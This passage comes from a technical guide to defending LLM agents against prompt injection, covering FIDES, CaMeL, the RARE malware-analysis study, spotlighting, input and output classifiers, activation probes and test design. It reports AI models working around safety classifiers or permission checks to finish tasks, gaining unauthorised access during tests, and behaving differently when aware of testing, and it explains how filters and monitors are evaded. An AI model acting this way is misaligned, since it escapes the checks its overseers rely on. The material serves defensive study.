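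FIDES let no real injections through on AgentDojo with its rules switched on, but 21 succeeded with them off, so hiding the text wasn't enough by itself. Blocking every injection depends on correct labels, which were easy to assign in this test because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if AgentDojo used it for an attack. An operator has to label fields without knowing where attackers will write. FIDES also doesn't prevent leaks through the choice or order of actions, such as when an agent fetches a web page only in certain cases.

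The table shows the share of tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average | 84% | 42% | 50% |

FIDES therefore recovered some of the work that the rules had blocked, but it still completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Some failures were intended, because many banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. Other failures happened because GPT-4o mixed up the labels. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over an ordinary agent under the same rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would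 probably make fewer such mistakes, but they still couldn't complete tasks that the rules forbid.

### What the protection costs in completed tasks

Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it finds while working. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test in which all 60 tasks require this. Its tasks also include useful instructions from outside sources, such as a shopping site's request to log in before paying, so a defence that ignores every outside instruction will fail them.

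The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack and the share of attacks that succeeded. DRIFT starts with a plan but lets a second check approve changes to it.

| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attacks succeeded | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% | 52% | 21% |
| Tool Filter | 8% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
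| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 7% | 2% | 25% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 1% | 37% | 1% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here because the agent completed no tasks. CaMeL fixed its program before the agent had seen the web page that showed what to do next. Tool Filter switched off tools that were needed later, and Progent's rule writer struggled to assign the right permissions among more than 30 tools.

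Li and colleagues conclude that these defences are far from ready for real use. That holds for general-purpose assistants, but the test probably exaggerates the loss for many businesses. Every task needed a changing plan, and the instructions told agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which is CaMeL's way of handling an action it can't clear by itself. An operator can make a rough estimate from the share d of its own tasks that need a changing plan:

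tasks completed = (1 − d) × 77% + d × 0%

CaMeL would complete about 69% of the tasks if d is 10% and about 39% if d is 50%. These estimates assume that its 77% completion rate on AgentDojo holds for tasks with a fixed plan.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues respond to the complaint about lost usefulness by recommending agents built for particular applications, where a developer can know the steps in advance. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models. Handling a refund or an alert follows much the same procedure every time, unlike an open-ended request such as "sort out my inbox".

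The security figures are also open to doubt. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have tested these designs mainly with attacks fixed in advance, and that filters also looked strong until attackers adapted to them. Ordinary code is a harder target than a filter, since an attacker can't use persuasive text to make it break a rule. But an attacker can look for a harmful action that the rules permit, and few researchers have tried to find one.

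### The RARE study: commands and evidence from a hostile file

A model that analyses malware has to read text from the attacker, so it can't be completely separated from that text. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what the surrounding software can do instead. The study covers cases in which a tool correctly extracts something from a file, but the system then treats it, without justification, as an instruction, proof of a claim, or an established fact in its notes. Santos-Grueiro calls these Representation-Confusion Attacks in Reverse Engineering (RARE).

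All the test files were harmless programs written for the study. Each came in a clean version and an altered one that passed the same checks of its behaviour but showed the model different text. The main experiment used 20 programs and two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which makes 40 cases for each condition:

| What Santos-Grueiro counted | Control in place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals, clean files | None | 0 of 40 |
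| Unsafe proposals, altered files | None | 35 of 40 |
| Unsafe proposals, altered files | File content shown only as data | 15 of 40 |
| Unsafe proposals authorised | Check outside the model | 0 of 15 |
| Matching requests from the analyst authorised | Check outside the model | 40 of 40 |
| False claims accepted | Count of supporting records | 23 of 40 |
| False claims accepted | The same count, after grouping records by origin | 0 of 40 |
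| True claims accepted | The same count, after grouping records by origin | 40 of 40 |

Showing the file's content only as data, separate from the analyst's instructions, prevented more than half of the unsafe proposals. The check outside the model stopped the rest. The model had to submit each request in a fixed form that named the tool, its inputs, its purpose and the records supporting the request. The software then checked that the tool was on an approved list, the inputs were valid and within limits, and the analyst had granted permission. It still authorised the same kind of request when it came from the analyst.

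Only eight of the 40 analyst requests led to a correctly completed task, so authorising a request didn't mean that the work succeeded. The zero result is also narrow, because Santos-Grueiro wrote both the planted actions and the rules, although both were fixed before the models responded. A real attacker would look for an action that the rules didn't cover.

The claims about evidence involve a subtler mistake, which is to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a program's author includes text that names password theft, but the program steals nothing. One tool lists the text among the program's strings, another shows it in reconstructed source code, and a third copies it into a summary of the program's capabilities. The model then has three records that mention password theft, and it might report that three tools agree. All three read the same text, so their agreement shows only that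 the program contains it.

The error can be large. Suppose one record makes password theft four times as likely, in terms of odds. Three independent records would have this effect:

odds after = odds before × 4 × 4 × 4

Three copies of one record should have the effect of a single record:

odds after = odds before × 4

If the chance was 10% beforehand (odds of 1 to 9), the first calculation gives about 88% and the second about 31%. Even 31% is too high if anyone could have written the text, as with ALIBI's stories.

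Santos-Grueiro's software recorded where each finding came from and kept the records outside the model's reach. Two checks used these records to assess identical drafts from the models. The simpler check counted the records that supported a claim and accepted 23 of the 40 false claims. The stricter check grouped records from the same place in the file, counted each group once, and accepted none. When Santos-Grueiro removed the information about shared origins, both checks made the same decisions, which shows that the grouping caused the difference.

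A further experiment used 16 new programs and three real analysis tools (Ghidra, r2pipe and angr). When a model combined their output, the simple count accepted the false claim in all 32 cases. With grouping, the software accepted none of the false claims and still accepted all 32 true ones. In half the cases, the tools had found the text in different places that all derived from one source. Grouping by exact location missed this shared source, so the software had to trace the records back further.

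In a subset of eight programs, no single tool produced enough support for the false claim. But relying on one tool would have been a poor solution. Of the 16 cases testing true claims, all passed with Ghidra alone, nine with r2pipe alone and five with angr alone.

Grouping corrects only for shared origins that the software has recorded, and two separate pieces of text can come from the same liar. It also doesn't correct the models' ordinary mistakes. With clean files, the software accepted an unsupported claim in six of 32 cases, with or without grouping.

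Other parts of the study were less conclusive. In the experiment with real tools, the planted instructions reached the models in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the unsafe action, so the outside check had nothing to stop. A test of stored notes also never produced the mistake it was meant to catch. In an earlier, exploratory experiment with 11,520 responses from four models, combining several protections around the model reduced the planted outcomes only from 38 to 28 in 480. The check on the final answers prevented none of those 28, and in 25 of them the check had looked at the wrong part of the answer.

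### False summaries

Limiting a model's actions does not correct a false summary. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make FIDES's second model write an empty summary without breaking any rule, and CaMeL's stated goals exclude such harms. An analyst who believes a false summary might then take the harmful action themselves, with full authority.

Santos-Grueiro's results offer a partial answer. In all 32 combined cases, the software had rejected the false claim, but the model still repeated it in a free-text part of the report. Santos-Grueiro then had ordinary code write the report from the checked claims alone, and none of the rejected claims reappeared as fact. A SOC can also use code to write the parts of a report that people act on, such as the name of the affected machine and the list of confirmed findings.

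This works where someone can specify what would count as proof. For example, a claim that a program contacted a certain server requires a record of the connection. No such rule determines whether a monitoring program is spyware or a legitimate security product, which is the question ALIBI's false stories exploited. For such judgements, the reader needs the original evidence and a warning that its author may have written it to mislead. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues caution that people may ignore references to sources if checking them takes too long, so the display should show the few records that matter first.

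### An alert-triage agent that can propose isolation but not carry it out

Isolating a machine means cutting it off from the network so that an intruder can't use it to reach others. An attacker could misuse this to make a SOC cut off its own payroll server. A SOC could let an agent recommend isolation without giving it the power to isolate anything.

Suppose an accountant's laptop, LT-214, contacts a known malicious server. The intruder has also planted text in a log field, saying that the payroll server PAY-01 is the source of the attack and needs isolating at once. The system could handle the alert in seven steps:

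1. Ordinary software gathers the alert and related events. It gives each record a number and notes which sensor produced it and who could have written each field.
2. A reading model, with no tools, examines the records. It returns fixed answers about each one, such as whether it shows an outgoing connection.
3. A planning model sees those answers and the record numbers but not the attacker's text. It can request more records about LT-214 through a read-only account. It has no tools for running commands, browsing the web or sending messages.
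4. If the evidence seems strong enough, the planning model fills in a request with an action, a machine, a reason from a fixed list and the numbers of the supporting records.
5. A checker confirms that the records exist and that the sensors, not a text field, identify the machine. It groups records by origin and requires two groups, at least one from a sensor that the intruder can't write to. It also limits the number of requests per hour.
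6. Ordinary software shows an analyst the machine, its owner, the effect of isolating it and the original records. Nothing on the screen comes from the model's free text.
7. If the analyst approves, a separate service isolates that machine. Only this service has the necessary password, and the approval covers only the exact request and expires after 15 minutes.

The planted text may lead the reading model to blame PAY-01. But the sensors recorded the connection from LT-214, so the checker would reject a request to isolate PAY-01, even if the same text appeared in three tools.

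An attacker could also manipulate the model into proposing nothing. If the agent could close alerts, an attacker who made LT-214 look harmless could get its alert closed without triggering any of the checks on isolation. This agent therefore can't close alerts. It can reorder them in the queue, and the most serious ones go straight to an analyst regardless of the agent's output, as in Canale's system.

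| What the attacker tries | What the system does | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| Order the agent to run a command | Provides no tool for running commands | A flaw in the surrounding software |
| Get PAY-01 isolated | Compares the request with the sensors' records | An intruder who really does control PAY-01 can make it look infected |
| Repeat one false claim through several tools | Counts it as one piece of evidence | Separate false records with no recorded link |
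| Make LT-214 look harmless | Keeps the alert open | The analyst may reach it too late |
| Flood the SOC with false requests | Limits requests per hour | A genuine request may have to wait |

The number of approvals stays manageable if only actions such as isolating a machine require them. In Canale's simulated network, the model received 85 alerts a day. If it looked up 20 records for each alert and every lookup needed approval, analysts would face 1,700 requests a day. If only isolation needed approval and the model proposed it for six machines, analysts would face six requests and could spend several minutes on each.

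Waiting for an analyst delays the response, and some attacks spread within minutes. The SOC could respond to the fastest ones with a fixed rule that isolates a laptop without using the model, for example when the laptop starts encrypting hundreds of files a minute. An intruder could trigger that rule on purpose, so it should apply only to machines that the organisation can do without for an hour.

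## Marking and filtering inputs and outputs

The checks around the triage agent stop a planted message from isolating the payroll server, but the message can still distort a summary or push a real alert down the queue. Operators therefore try to reduce the number of planted messages that succeed. They can label text from outsiders before the model reads it, screen it for signs of an attack, monitor the model's internal activity, and screen the answer before anyone relies on it. Each layer misses some attacks, and most also interfere with some harmless text.

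### Marking outsiders' text

Microsoft developed a method called spotlighting, which alters untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. The application also explains the alteration in the system prompt and tells the model not to obey instructions in text marked this way. Spotlighting has three versions:

- Delimiting puts a randomised marker before and after the text.
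- Datamarking puts a special character between the words throughout the text.
- Encoding converts the text into a standard code, such as base64, that the model can decode.

Randomising the marker makes it harder for an outsider to predict it and fake the end of the marked block. Datamarking is less exposed to this because the marker runs through the whole text. Encoding separates the two kinds of text most clearly, but a weaker model may make mistakes when decoding. Base64 also makes text about a third longer, because it uses four characters for every three bytes. Apart from that, marking adds almost no overhead, as it needs no extra model.

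When Pandey and Bhujang had a model classify log events, marking helped against false claims of authority but not against text that imitated the log's structure. Markers help only if the model gives them more weight than the style of the text, and Ye and colleagues found that style often has more influence. The application also has to mark the right text, since markers around a document don't protect against instructions hidden in a chat template.

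### Training a model to rank instructions

Before deployment, developers can train a model on examples in which a document or a user contradicts the operator, and reward it for following the higher-ranked source. An operator benefits by choosing a well-trained model, but can then adjust the ranking only by giving clear instructions in the system prompt.

The benefit varies with the task. VentureBeat reports tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with and without added safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, an injection failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Added safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. The results reflect all of the model's training, so they don't isolate the effect of ranking instructions.

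If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 86% of attacks would have worked within ten attempts. The lower figure after 200 attempts suggests that some attacks worked quickly while others kept failing.

Newer models are more resistant to some attacks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside test of indirect injection. But it is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. An upgrade that makes indirect injection harder may therefore help an attacker who pretends to have permission.

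### Screening the input

An input classifier scores how closely a text resembles an attack. If the score is above a threshold, the application blocks the text or takes another precaution. Microsoft trained one such classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. Prompt Shields alerts can appear in Microsoft's security portal, where a security operations centre can compare them with other signs of an intrusion.

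A classifier usually adds little delay because it reads the text without writing a long answer. Setting its threshold is difficult because a lower one catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Claude Fable 5's classifier blocked almost all biology questions at release, including many that were almost certainly harmless. Flagged questions went to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic chose this very cautious setting, though it expected users to be frustrated, because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. Harmful and legitimate biology can also look alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

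In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block and retrained it on new examples created from them. In the company's tests, the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic also checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests, but the announcement doesn't give the share it missed, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from more accurate classification rather than a more permissive threshold.

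Security work has the same problem. Anthropic used a wider safety margin on cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, and accepted that the filter would block some harmless work. It still expected fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had produced at launch. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications now send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves, and security teams can apply for adjusted safeguards. A company that builds a malware scanner on the API needs to arrange both before relying on the answers.

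### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are attacks, and a filter catches 95% of the attacks but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless inputs:

real alarms = 1,000 × 95% = 950

false alarms = 999,000 × 1% = 9,990

The filter raises 10,940 alarms, of which about 9% are real, and misses 50 attacks. If an analyst spends three minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes 547 hours.

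With a for the share of inputs that are attacks, d for the share of attacks the filter catches and f for the share of harmless inputs it flags, the general formula is

share of alarms that are real = a × d / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

The table keeps the same filter and changes only the number of attacks:

| Attacks per million inputs | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
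| 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

The top row resembles a laboratory test in which half the examples are attacks. The attack rate in the bottom row is closer to what Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web. A supplier can therefore truthfully report that 99% of its filter's alarms are correct, even if almost all the alarms a customer sees are false.

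Reducing false alarms often helps more than catching the last few attacks. In the original example, a perfect detection rate would add only 50 real alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.05% would remove about 9,490 false alarms, and about two-thirds of the remaining alarms would be real.

False alarms do little harm if nobody has to read them. The furniture shop could leave every flagged product review out of the assistant's context and lose about 1% of the harmless reviews. A SOC can't discard flagged log entries so easily, because an entry that contains an injection is probably evidence of an intruder. It could keep the entry and move the alert up the queue, so that the injection draws analysts' attention to the attack.

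### Text that gives a filter nothing to match

A classifier learns which features are more common in attacks than in harmless text. The strength of a feature as evidence is

P(feature | attack) / P(feature | harmless)

An order to disregard earlier instructions is rare in ordinary documents, so the ratio is high and a filter can easily recognise the attack. But an instruction to restart a service is normal in a repair log, so the ratio may be close to 1. A filter trained mainly on blatant orders will miss an attack written like a repair instruction, which is probably why the commercial filters in Shah's tests missed nearly all the attacks in cloud logs.

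*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) calls ambiguity the "Achilles' heel" of guardrails. A question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the wording may not show which. Harmful intent can also emerge gradually over a conversation, so a filter that checks one message at a time finds nothing unusual. Vassilev supports this with examples and earlier research but doesn't measure how much ambiguity reduces detection.

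A false story is even harder to detect. Suppose an intruder writes in a log field that a series of failed logins came from a scheduled backup test. The sentence contains no instruction and doesn't mention AI, and an honest administrator might have written the same words. A filter can't determine from the sentence whether the test took place.

Under Pant and colleagues' formula, the best possible filter is wrong half the time if honest and false explanations are equally common and identically worded, because the distance between them is then zero. More training on the text can't improve this. Ordinary software could instead check whether the test appears in the organisation's record of planned work, much as Choi and colleagues suggest checking a program's claims about its maker.

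### Removing suspicious text with a second model

Some applications use a second model to remove instructions from a document before the main model reads it. This can preserve the useful parts of an email that a classifier would block entirely because of one sentence.

Rewriting is slow because the second model has to generate the whole document again, one token at a time. At 100 tokens a second, a 3,000-token document takes 30 seconds. Having the model list the passages to delete, and letting ordinary code delete them, is faster and also prevents the model from adding anything to the document.

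The second model has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to manipulate it too. The second model may also remove text that the main model needs. In a recipe or a repair manual, the instructions are the content, and in a security log the suspicious text may be evidence. The cleaning would probably leave a false story in place, since the story contains no instruction to remove.

### Reading the model's internal activity

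As the model processes text, a small program called a probe can check its activations for signs of an attack. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

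In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model calculates these activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, they estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

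The training examples had one label for the whole conversation, but the probe had to give a score at every token so that it could stop a harmful answer partway through. A harmful conversation often begins harmlessly, so training the probe to give every token the same label would teach it to distrust ordinary openings. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes:

- They averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word wouldn't set off an alarm.
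- They gave more weight in training to the places where the probe was most confident of harm. This let it rate the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless without a penalty.

The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. This nearly matched the result of a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. But the attacks came from existing records, so nobody had adapted them to the probe. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

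Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a business that uses a model through an API has to rely on the supplier for any probe. Someone who hosts an open-weight model can build their own, but will generally need a new one when they change models.

Similar methods may help with prompt injection. Microsoft has developed TaskTracker, which uses changes in a model's activations to detect when outside text has diverted the model from its task. The experiments by Ye and colleagues support the idea, since a measure based on activations predicted which injections would work.

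### Restricting the form of the answer

The software can also limit the model's output to a fixed format, such as one of four severity labels. Before drawing each token, the software sets to zero the probability of any token that would break the format. This adds little delay and raises no false alarms, but when the model is uncertain, it can force an answer that doesn't fit the input.

A fixed format can keep a fraudulent link out of a field that accepts only a number, but the triage experiments showed that it can't stop an attacker who wants one of the permitted answers, such as the label "benign".

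### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Output classifiers examine the model's answer. Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers, which guard against jailbreaks, on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules that define permitted and forbidden content.

The original version, described in 2025, had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Anthropic reports that the classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless questions by 0.38%. In a public contest, participants found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a subject.

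When filters read the prompt and the answer separately, attackers could get past them by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put together, or by getting the model to answer in terms whose meaning was clear only from the prompt. These methods also made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with another.

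Cunningham and colleagues closed much of this gap with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt as the model generates it. It cost more to run than the older pair, so they developed a cheaper system for regular use:

1. A probe scores every exchange while the model is answering.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange.
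3. The software combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier.
4. If the combined score is too high, the system stops the answer.

The probe can be oversensitive because its alarms lead to another check instead of a refusal. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges for a further check, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

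The table compares four designs. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| Design | Computing cost of the filter (older pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
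| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the older pair added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as the original version did, the newest design would add less than 1%.

The improvement in security is less certain. Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on the older pair, and one in about 198,000 attempts on the newest design. Even if the two were equally secure, a result this favourable to the new design would occur about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the protected model between designs, and the questions and rewards during the research.

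No attack on the newest design got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions in about 1,736 hours of work. This is strong evidence that breaking the design takes effort, but not that it is impossible. Expert red-teamers working outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older pair refused only 0.073% of traffic.

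All of these results concern weapons, so they don't show how well a similar filter would catch an injection in a delivery note. For some outputs, ordinary code is more dependable than a classifier. The furniture shop could use code to remove every link that doesn't lead to its own payment page, whatever text the model generates about it. The code has to recognise every link format, because EchoLeak got past a filter that missed one.

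An agent can also get around a filter without an attacker's help. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. Operators should record what an agent does after it is blocked, since it may try to reach the same result another way.

### Asking the model to assess the conversation

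Anthropic also has Claude assess a conversation for safety immediately after each response. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction to state whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a one-sentence reason and a priority score for human review. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to write only a few more tokens.

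On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%, the same as in the worked example above, so a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 false alarms. The priority score makes these more manageable because reviewers can start with the most serious cases. Zhang and colleagues used the stronger classifier as the standard, so the percentages don't count harmful conversations that both systems missed.

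Anthropic has used the method to find large-scale misuse that its other methods missed. But it assesses a response the model has already written, so it is better suited to finding misuse than to preventing the first harmful answer.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that self-assessment is circular, because a model that a prompt has persuaded to cooperate must then recognise that the conversation was harmful. A separate classifier may understand less of the conversation, but the attacker hasn't already persuaded it to cooperate. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that the model can't override, which is sensible because the two are unlikely to fail in the same way.

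Monitoring also reduces privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. It is developing a version that runs the checks on data stored in the customer's own systems.

### What the NIST proof shows

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Apostol Vassilev, who also led the agency's taxonomy of attacks, wrote the proof, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it in May. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's work of 1931, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unproved.

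Vassilev represents a guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof. The main theorem assumes that the checker and its policy stay fixed, prompts can be any length, and computing power is unlimited. A second theorem covers models with a finite context. For a forbidden prompt x and a number n, the proof considers the statement

every program that outputs x is longer than n

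The argument then has four steps:

1. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true for some of them.
2. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of one of these true statements. A program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found that case, then output the prompt.
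3. The search program needs only some fixed code and the number n. Its length grows with log n, so for a large enough n it is shorter than n.
4. A program shorter than n has now output a prompt that no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement.

The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that can produce a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail will block it. Vassilev concludes that, for any policy, some harmful prompt will evade it, but this doesn't follow from the theorem alone. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would be useless, yet no prompt could evade it, and the theorem would still apply to its checker. A proof of Vassilev's conclusion would also have to assume something about the harmless prompts that the guardrail must allow.

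A model with a finite context can receive only finitely many different prompts, so a complete list of correct decisions could exist in principle. But Vassilev points out that there are far too many prompts for anyone to test.

The conclusion is still plausible, because researchers keep finding prompts that get past real filters. But the proof doesn't show how many such prompts exist, how hard they are to find or how often attackers will succeed, and it gives attackers no method for finding them. It also doesn't undermine every control outside the model. Vassilev's definition of guardrails includes approval steps and limits on actions, but a limit can work without recognising a harmful prompt, as when payment software refuses any refund above £50.

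NIST advises continuing to search for weaknesses, updating the guardrails and limiting the harm when an attack works. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocked over 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. Because that figure covers a known technique, it gives little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

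### When filters are worth using

Filters are useful against crude attacks because attackers often copy one another's wording. A filter can easily block copied text, which leaves people more time for unusual cases. It can also warn a SOC early that somebody is trying to manipulate its model, even if the model would have ignored the text.

If a filter catches a share d of attacks and a share s of the rest succeed, the expected number of successful attacks is

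n × a × (1 − d) × s

The furniture shop's earlier estimate was up to 20 attacks a year, of which 5% would work, or up to one success a year. A filter that caught 80% of attacks would reduce this to 0.2 if the rest still worked 5% of the time. Their success rate may well be higher, because text that fits its surroundings can be both harder to detect and more likely to work on the model. The shop should therefore measure s again on attacks that get past the filter.

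Adding filters helps most when they make different mistakes. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but could still miss 10% if they relied on the same features. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate classifiers' scores were more similar to each other than to the probe's, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

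A filter cannot catch text that never passes through it. Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an article in The Next Web, reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A smaller business can make the same kind of mistake by screening customers' messages but not the delivery notes that reach the model through the order system.

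## Testing the defences before release and watching them in use

Testing a filter in isolation shows how many attacks it catches, but not whether some text, such as delivery notes, never passes through it. To find such gaps, a team has to test the complete system, with text arriving by the same routes as in real use. This test also lets the operator measure s, the share of attacks that succeed, for its own system.

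### Designing a test

A test needs an attacker's goal that ordinary code can check. "The assistant refunds somebody else's order" is a good goal because a program can look for the payment, whereas two reviewers could disagree about whether "the assistant behaves strangely". For a triage model, the goal might be to close an alert that came from a real intrusion. Each goal should pair a text source that an outsider can write to with a harm the system could do.

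Testers learn more if they record separately whether the planted text reached the model, whether the model proposed the harmful action, and whether the system carried it out. Suppose the furniture shop plants 1,000 delivery notes, of which 900 reach the model. The model proposes 90 improper refunds, and the payment software blocks them all. The final count of improper refunds is zero, but the separate records show the shop that only the payment software stopped these refunds, so it must not loosen that check.

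The test should run on a copy of the live service with the same model version, system prompt, tools, filters and permissions, but with invented customers and a payment account that holds no real money. The team also has to confirm that the copy is cut off from the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

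Realism also matters because models can sometimes recognise a test. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). These audits examined general behaviour, not prompt injection, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. An obviously artificial test may therefore give a misleading result in either direction.

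The same test should include harmless cases, because otherwise a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Some should be difficult, such as a customer pasting in a suspicious email to ask whether it came from the shop. Harmless cases also show how often the agent does damage without an attacker. In tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), agents worked in realistic office applications with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. A team that counted every bad action in its attack trials as a successful attack would wrongly attribute mistakes like these to attackers.

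Testers should make about as many attempts as an attacker could make by the same route. A stranger who emails an office assistant may get one or two chances before somebody notices, while a customer who can press "regenerate" may get hundreds.

### AgentDojo and fixed test sets

Many of the results for defences such as CaMeL and FIDES come from AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack workspace. An agent receives one of 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and a tool result it needs for the task contains an injection. Combining the tasks with the attackers' goals gives 629 security cases. Code then checks the simulated accounts and messages to see what the agent did.

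AgentDojo measures the share of tasks an agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. A team can use it to compare two defences under identical conditions without human judges.

AgentDojo is designed so that people can add new tasks and attacks. But a team that runs only the supplied attacks is using a fixed test set, which makes a defence look stronger than it is. The defence's developers can see the attacks and adjust the defence until it stops them, and a filter may have learned the attacks' wording during training. The attacks also don't adapt when they fail. The simulation leaves out details of the real system too, which is why AgentDojo missed most of the attacks that worked on GitHub.

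A new model can also look safer than an old one because nobody has yet written attacks for it. OpenAI tested several models on a fixed set of jailbreaks and warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score lower partly because the prompts were designed to break earlier models.

One remedy is to keep some attackers out of the training. Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed set came from an automated attacker that had produced none of Astra's training data. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that converse with the model, adapt after each answer and differ considerably from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models against them too, which is stronger evidence of general resistance than a high score on familiar prompts.

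### When the attacker adapts

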